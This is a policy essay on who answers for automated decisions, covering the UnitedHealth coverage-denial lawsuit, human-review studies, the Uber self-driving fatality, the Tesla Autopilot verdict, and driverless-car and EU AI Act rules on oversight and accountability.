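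The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under the federal programme. The families of two members who died brought the case in November 2023. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, they allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to replace doctors' judgment and stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide".

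Whether a prediction is a guide depends partly on what happens to employees who don't follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* recounts a report by the news site STAT that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average, a case manager could still give one patient an extra week, but only by sending others home sooner. Either way, a reviewer who acted on a disagreement with the tool would have risked missing the goal. If STAT's account is right, whoever set that goal had more influence over how long patients stayed than the people reviewing their cases.

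The court has not yet ruled on these claims. In February 2025 it let part of the case proceed, and later that year it refused to narrow discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs can now seek evidence on the tool's development goals and on whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' judgment. HMP Global Events' *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) adds that the company must disclose who was involved in designing the tool.

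Getting a court order for the names took a lawsuit and more than two years. UnitedHealth may have known who was responsible for what, but that does not help patients who cannot find out. The case has moved slowly since then. On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its formal answer to the claims and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses.

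### What California requires, and of whom

California's SB 1120, also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025 and prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

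SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which includes a fixed list like PXDX. Australia's policy on AI in government, by contrast, would probably not have covered Robodebt. A doctor who clears 50 claims in ten seconds cannot have considered any patient's history, so an insurer that worked this way under SB 1120 would appear to be breaking the law.

It is less clear how SB 1120 applies to a doctor who spends, say, 60 seconds per claim, because the law sets no minimum review time and no maximum caseload. An insurer can still give its doctors monthly targets and score them on speed. A doctor who has a minute to look at a file and a reason to hurry can truthfully say they considered it, and a regulator would have trouble proving otherwise.

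The insurer still chooses the tool and decides which claims to send to a doctor. California requires insurers to involve practising health care providers in developing their criteria, and SB 1120 requires them to review the tool's performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tool. But SB 1120 does not say who in the company must choose the criteria, act on the performance reviews or set the reviewers' quotas.

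An older provision of California's health plan law comes closer to naming an owner. Each health plan must employ or designate a medical director, licensed in the state, who ensures that its process for approving and denying care complies with the law. The director's duty covers the whole process, and the role could pass the first test of ownership because the plan must fill it before anything goes wrong. The second test is harder to pass, because a medical director who cannot hire reviewers or overrule the finance department lacks the means to carry out that duty.

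SB 1120 would not help patients like those in the UnitedHealth case, even in California, because federal rules govern their Medicare Advantage plans. The Act also generally does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

### What reviewers miss when they do look

Even if an insurer hired the 78 doctors, they might still miss some of the software's mistakes. SB 1120 is based on the assumption that a qualified person who actually examines a case will catch them, but experiments only partly support this.

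*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports a trial in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

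Half the participants saw the AI's advice first. The other half had to commit to an answer before seeing it and could then revise. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's advice.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Cognitive forcing, which had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, did not help. In the last block, that group ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The cognitive forcing group's first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so they could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but on balance they were giving up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

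Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. They were not rushed, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked. Five minutes per claim might therefore help less than you would expect from the arithmetic.

An AI that is always wrong is a strange test, because a real malfunction would probably be more subtle. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken, so confusion about the images may explain some of the final drop. But participants already did worse with the AI than on their own in the second and third blocks, before the mismatched images appeared.

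Radiologists have made similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but did not eliminate it. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

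Some evidence points the other way, including results from the same heart-sound trial. When the AI was right 60% of the time or less, participants working with it did better than the AI alone. In the final block its advice was wrong every time, yet participants still got 58% of the answers right, so they must have rejected the advice in more than half the cases. In the large analysis cited by Wilson and colleagues, combining people and AI also brought gains where the AI was no better than the people. AI advice can also be valuable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate diagnosis far more likely and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

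Reviewers therefore seem to be most useful when the system is bad, which is also when somebody should switch it off. But they see one case at a time, so they are poorly placed to notice when that is needed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share accountability, since they can track a system's results across many patients. An insurer could track its appeals in the same way. If outside doctors kept reversing denials of one test, whoever controls the list would have good reason to remove that test from it.

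### Who feels responsible

Review is also supposed to keep a human responsible for the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people still feel responsible when software narrows their choices. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The last situation ended in a crash whatever participants chose, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

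Participants who oversaw the drone with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more options. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The group with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine situations, which made the drone safer, because the AI always left the correct action available.

The overseers who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the AI's developer, whom all four groups held about equally responsible. The researchers did not ask about the company that operated the drone, and they measured how responsible overseers felt, which may differ from how much an angry public or a court would blame them. The participants were also online volunteers with nothing at stake. Even so, a medical director looking at a batch of proposed denials and a submit button is in much the same position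 as the group with one option. Participants in that group could also refuse by rejecting every action, but they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. The researchers suggest that refusing looked like a pseudo-choice because it could not solve the drone's problem.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green takes this evidence as a reason to distrust policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, 41 of which he reviewed in a 2022 paper. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Green argues that these policies often rely on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably. If he is right, the harm goes beyond missed errors. An agency can adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too risky by promising that a person will check it, and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

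Green was writing about governments, but PXDX fits his argument well. A doctor had to review each denial, but Cigna found a way to get doctors' signatures in 1.2 seconds each, so it could still deny claims in bulk. Without the review requirement, the company would have had to admit that software was turning the claims down, and patients and regulators might have objected years earlier.

Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review that justification. Under the same rule, an insurer would have had to test whether its doctors could catch wrongful denials at the planned pace, and a short trial would have been enough.

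The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. But it says failures often result from poor implementation or a lack of control over the system, and argues that oversight can be effective if an organisation structures it carefully. On this view, Cigna shows what happens when a company removes the conditions that make review work, and is weak evidence about doctors who have the records and the time to read them.

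A second reply is that catching errors is only one of a reviewer's jobs. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people in these systems may also be there to justify a decision or slow it down. A doctor who misses some of the software's mistakes can still explain a refusal to the patient. A five-minute review also limits how many claims an insurer can afford to refuse, even if the doctor always agrees with the software.

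The evidence favours Green on the design of policies and his critics on the value of reviewers.

If a rule requires only that a person take part, insurers have an incentive to keep that person's involvement to a minimum. They have a reason to slow down when compliance depends on whether reviewers catch wrongful denials, and a senior person is accountable if reviewers don't.

### The Joint Committee's conditions

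The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in a report published on 14 September 2026. It concluded that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's summary of the report, a person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

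Cigna's doctors failed the first condition because they did not see the patients' records. The participants in the heart-sound trial had the recordings, but all they knew about the AI's reliability was an accuracy figure that was no longer true. A reviewer needs current facts about both the system and the case to be informed. Independence is harder to secure. A target of staying within 1% of the algorithm's projection would undermine it no matter how much the reviewer knew, and a monthly scorecard on speed might too.

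Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time available. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and adequate training, log each override with the reasons for it, and make sure reviewers can influence senior decisions. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed their staff were meaningfully involved, but the evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise.

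In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the Committee also objected that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It argued that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for it, and called for a dedicated AI Bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that people would also have a right to know when an organisation uses AI in decisions that significantly affect them, and to an explanation they can understand of what the AI is for.

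These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government made no commitments by the deadline.

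## The Uber crash and the laws for driverless cars

Unlike an insurer's reviewers, who can be given more time for each file, someone supervising an automated car may have only seconds to act, often after hours without incident. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, which put her on the loop.

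### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

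Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated her either as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for such pedestrians and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met them.

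The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such emergencies so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres and no alert sounded.

By then the car could not avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

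The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had solved both technical problems, and it left Volvo's braking on.

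### The driver and the company

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The car's forward-facing camera made the road look darker than it was, and its video seems to support Vasquez's account because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. When police restaged the scene at night, an officer driving slowly towards it could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

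Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

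The National Transportation Safety Board gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of safety drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Research has found that the more reliable a system is, the worse people are at noticing when it fails. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving. The other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of the methamphetamine in her blood.

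Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. To run more cars, it then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make logging easier. The driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no colleague was there to object if the driver used a phone.

Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. During the same period, it removed the second person from the car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

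The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. This person might pass the first test of ownership, because Uber had assigned the job before the crash. But they lacked the expertise and regular information the job required, and they were also responsible for keeping the test cars in operation.

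Arizona did not make up for this, because it required no application to test self-driving cars, only that someone inside or outside the vehicle could direct its movement if necessary. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of its development and testing teams. It also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

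### Why only the driver was charged

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death (Fortune, 2019). The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the criminal file to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and did not mention any of Uber's managers. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

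The NTSB adopted its report, including the findings about Uber's management, more than eight months later. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and on 28 July 2023 the judge put her on supervised probation for three years (Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

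These outcomes are consistent with the NTSB's findings, because the agency investigates causes and does not assign blame, and a decision can contribute to a death without being a crime. Vasquez's conduct was much easier to prosecute, since one person had watched a screen for a measurable number of seconds. Uber had made several choices over months, such as removing the second operator and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Each had a technical or commercial reason, and nobody at Uber had the sole job of assessing their combined effect.

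### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". In his Observer column *Moral crumple zones*, John Naughton places Uber's safety driver alongside the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

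Vasquez doesn't fit the term well, because she had more control than it implies. She had enough time to brake, and a clear rule prohibited phones. Watching the road was her job, and the blame she received was justified. Excusing her because the job was tedious would give other safety drivers less reason to do it.

But Elish's comparison also concerns who escapes blame. Uber relied for safety on one person staying alert through long stretches of uneventful driving, and its own disciplinary records showed that drivers sometimes failed to do so. A more careful driver would probably have saved Herzberg that night, but Uber's other cars would still have depended on a single driver who might be looking at a phone. Uber paid a settlement and lost its testing site in Arizona, but only the driver, who had no say in how many people were in the car, was convicted of a crime.

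Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had made that fault likely, so the evidence doesn't support calling her either a scapegoat or solely responsible.

### How a jury divided the blame

A civil jury can express that kind of judgment as percentages, as one did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case was about a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but which the driver must supervise at all times.

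On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and while he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had settled and was not part of the trial, but Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over the death of a driver who had been drinking, but here the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge largely rejected Tesla's argument before trial and held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

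The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Some reports, such as *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, give a total of $329 million because they include the compensation attributed to McGee.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests in court, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This seems to confuse how much each party contributed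 to the harm, which the jury's percentages measure, with how badly a party behaved, which is what punitive damages depend on. A company could behave very badly and still cause only a third of an accident.

A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a more serious objection. It opposes a legal duty to adopt car features that are not yet standard (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Manufacturers would struggle to predict which features a jury would expect. But if following the industry standard were always enough, manufacturers would have little reason to improve on it, even after learning that drivers were misusing a system.

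The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce them from $200 million to just under $130 million. A Florida bill that would have restricted such claims died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek. The appeal was still pending after the July briefs.

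Whatever the appeal court decides, the judgment is against Tesla as a company. The jury did not have to determine who at Tesla had decided which roads Autopilot would work on or how closely it would monitor drivers. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash. Laws for driverless cars are meant to settle in advance who will answer for the driving.

### California sends the notice to the manufacturer

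Until recently, a California police officer who saw a driverless car run a red light could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to receive it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since 1 July, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

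The notice carries no fine, but the DMV also controls the companies' permits. In October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, then one of the largest operators, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. One of the DMV's reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Wheelfront, a motoring site, overstates how free the companies were when it calls the change a partial correction after more than two years in which driverless cars broke traffic laws with "zero consequences".

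An ordinary fine would mean little to a large manufacturer anyway. The notices could be more useful for finding faults, because cars in the same fleet generally run the same software. A driverless car that runs a red light, unlike a human driver who does, may have a fault that every car in the fleet shares. A manufacturer that treats each notice as a separate case will miss this. California's rules on notices make the company responsible but let it decide which employee should look for the pattern and whether that person can take the cars off the road.

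### Germany requires a human supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a technical supervisor, whom the Act defines as a natural person (not a company) who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and authorise manoeuvres. The vehicle's keeper, typically the business that runs it, must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

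Under the German law, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the car can get past only by crossing a solid white line, the car must stop safely by itself and propose a way round, which the supervisor then accepts or refuses. The supervisor has time to think because the car is already in a safe state, whereas Vasquez had about a second to respond to an emergency and no warning from Uber's software.

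Germany thus requires a human supervisor, but that person decides on individual manoeuvres and does not choose the software or the area where the cars run. An employer could also assign one supervisor too many cars to follow properly. If someone died as a result, prosecutors might again find it easiest to examine what the supervisor did. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor's liability for damages, which removes much of the financial risk, but it can't protect anyone from a conviction for negligence.

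### Britain registers a company and a manager

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from people in the car more completely. Before a car can legally count as self-driving in Britain, the government must authorise it, and a "person", which in British statutes normally includes companies, must be its authorised self-driving entity at all times. The law firm CMS, in its paper *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, expects the entity usually to be the manufacturer or developer. The entity is responsible for how the car drives, and the government will publish its name on a register.

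Some of these cars will still need a user-in-charge, someone who is not driving but sits where they could take control. While the car drives itself, this person is not guilty of offences that result from how it drives, such as speeding. They lose this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in time. They still have other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

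Other cars will make journeys with no user-in-charge, and may have nobody on board. A licensed operator must then detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator can be a company too, and may or may not be the one that developed the car. Two companies could therefore answer for a robotaxi trip, one for the driving and the other for dealing with a breakdown.

The Act does make an individual inside the company accountable. The self-driving entity must appoint a nominated manager, who is responsible for the information the company gives the authorities. If the company provides false safety information or withholds something important, the manager can also be guilty of an offence, unless they took proper care to prevent it.

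This is narrower than owning the system, because the manager vouches for what the company tells the government, while someone else may decide how the car brakes or how many people monitor it. But regulators can only judge the risks they hear about. After Robodebt, investigators spent years establishing who had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman. A manager who could be prosecuted for a misleading safety file has a strong reason to ask engineers what is missing from it. Whether that manager could also delay a launch would depend on the company.

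Britain has yet to bring much of this into force. Carrilho's summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the target for full implementation. Even then, the immunity would not cover someone in Vasquez's position, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and she was supervising an experimental one. It also would not cover a driver like McGee, whose car required him to keep watching the road.

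## The EU AI Act: who oversees and who answers

Britain's law on self-driving cars requires a nominated manager inside the company, but it covers only one kind of product. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI in many fields, including hiring, credit and policing. It places most of its duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Both are usually organisations. The deployer must choose people to oversee a high-risk system, and someone must sign a declaration for the provider, but the Act does not require any of these people to be the one who decided to use the system.

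Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and the rules for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027.

### A hiring tool, from vendor to employer

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and sets it to reject any that score below 60. Under the Act, software that filters job applications is high-risk. The vendor is the "provider" and the retailer is the "deployer".

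| Provision | Who has the duty | Which individuals the text mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design for oversight | Provider | Future overseers, by role |
| Article 17, accountability framework | Provider | Management and staff, by responsibility |
| Article 47 and Annex V, declaration of conformity | Provider | A signatory, by name and function |
| Article 26(2), assigning oversight | Deployer | Overseers whom the deployer picks |
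| Article 26(5), monitoring and suspension | Deployer | None |
| Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Some deployers | None |

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. Recruiters overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its scores, override them and stop the tool. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this requirement may not achieve much, since few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed the AI getting worse.

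For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities. Hiring tools have no such rule, so Article 14 would let the retailer's software reject applicants by itself as long as somebody could step in.

Article 17 requires the vendor to keep a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for matters such as testing, data and incident reports. It must include "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The vendor can write that framework using only job titles. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes an example that assigns regulatory strategy to a "legal profile" and incident reporting to a quality manager. The example's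 summary table gives risk management to the chief data officer or an "AI System Owner", but its explanation suggests the chief risk officer, so a reader can't tell which executive would be responsible for the risk. AESIA adds that in a small company the AI system manager might handle both data and risk, which would bring one person closer to being responsible for the system.

A European standard on quality management may lead vendors to involve more senior people. Its 2025 draft assigns responsibility to top management, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline of the law, records that the standards bodies published a quality management standard for AI providers in October 2026. Vendors will be free to comply with the law in other ways.

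The retailer's main duties concern its use of the tool. *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Cigna's doctors had the competence and the formal authority, but 1.2 seconds per claim would probably not count as the necessary support. The same article leaves the retailer free to organise its own staff and resources, so it could choose two junior recruiters or the head of recruitment, provided they can do the job.

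The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and monitor how the tool performs. If the retailer has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the regulator. The Act doesn't specify who at the retailer decides this. A recruiter with a stop button can halt the tool for an afternoon, but someone more senior would have to decide to keep it off for a month when the company needs 500 warehouse staff before Christmas.

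*Article 27* also requires some deployers, though not the retailer, to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital buying the same tool would probably have to assess it before first using it. The hospital would describe the risks, the human oversight and its "arrangements for internal governance", then send the results to the regulator, but it would not need the regulator's approval. In describing its governance, it could name an owner or describe a committee.

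### What the signature covers

The vendor must sign a declaration of conformity for the tool and keep it for ten years after putting the tool on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity* sets out. This is the only step in the table that requires a name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V*, the declaration must include the signatory's name and function and the party on whose behalf they sign. It must also state that the provider has "sole responsibility" for issuing it, so the individual's signature binds the company.

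When the vendor draws up the declaration, it takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The hiring tool's vendor is thus certifying that recruiters can oversee the software, but it can't certify that the retailer's recruiters do so. The declaration also doesn't cover the retailer's choice of 60 as the cut-off.

The Act sets no minimum rank for the signatory, who could be the chief executive or a compliance officer. It also does not require an outside body to check the tool first. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need such a check, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. If the declaration is false, the vendor can be fined, but the signatory faces no penalty under the Act itself, unlike the nominated manager of a British self-driving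 entity.

The retailer could also have to sign a declaration. If it adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 would probably make it the provider, because it had turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments would then require the chatbot's original provider to share its documentation and known failure modes, unless that provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to include that prohibition in their terms. If they did, someone at the retailer would be signing a declaration for software whose weaknesses the company had no right under the Act to learn about.

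### Who decided to use the tool?

No article requires the retailer to record who chose the tool, who set the cut-off at 60 or who can permanently drop the tool. Article 14 lets an overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. This covers one part of human-in-command, as described in the Commission's 2019 guidelines, but not oversight of the system as a whole.

A recruiter who oversees the tool meets some of the tests of ownership. The retailer must choose the recruiter and give them authority, but that authority only has to cover oversight. The recruiter can overturn the rejection of an applicant who scored 58, but may have no say in whether the cut-off should be 60. They see the scores, but complaints from rejected applicants may go to another department. The Act also provides no forum in which recruiters must explain how they oversaw the tool, and they answer to their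 own manager, who may have bought the tool.

Public authorities have to register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. The entry includes the name of the person who submits it, but that may well be the official who filled in the form rather than the person who answers for the system's use.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, already gives applicants some protection. People have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to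 use the personal data.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

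The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have left the applicant unable to get an explanation from either the lender or the organisation that calculated the score.

The judgment makes the agency answer for the score, but the lender still chooses how much to rely on it. One lender may treat a score as one factor among several, while another refuses everyone below a cut-off. The same score therefore determines the outcome only at the second lender. Someone there chose to apply the cut-off, but neither Article 22 nor the judgment requires the lender to identify that person.

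The Court's reasoning may extend to hiring. If the retailer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, Article 22 may still apply even if a recruiter clicks to confirm each rejection. But the vendor isn't necessarily in SCHUFA's position. If it handles applications only on the retailer's instructions, it is not a controller, so the retailer would have to answer for the rejections.

Baum and Laux argue that an overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than the person in the loop whom lawyers commonly take Article 22 to require. This seems right if the overseer looks at the results as a whole, because it would then be easier to see that the tool was marking down applicants with career breaks.

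### Fines and compensation

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for most breaches of the Act's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The fines apply to "operators", which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. An employee of the retailer is not an operator, though a self-employed recruiter could be.

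Employees may still have to answer questions. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against most companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and its inspectors can ask staff for explanations. If a model developer sold a hiring tool, inspectors could ask an engineer to say who chose its default cut-off. The Office could then fine the company and would publish its name, but the amending law gives it no power to fine the engineer for the company's breach.

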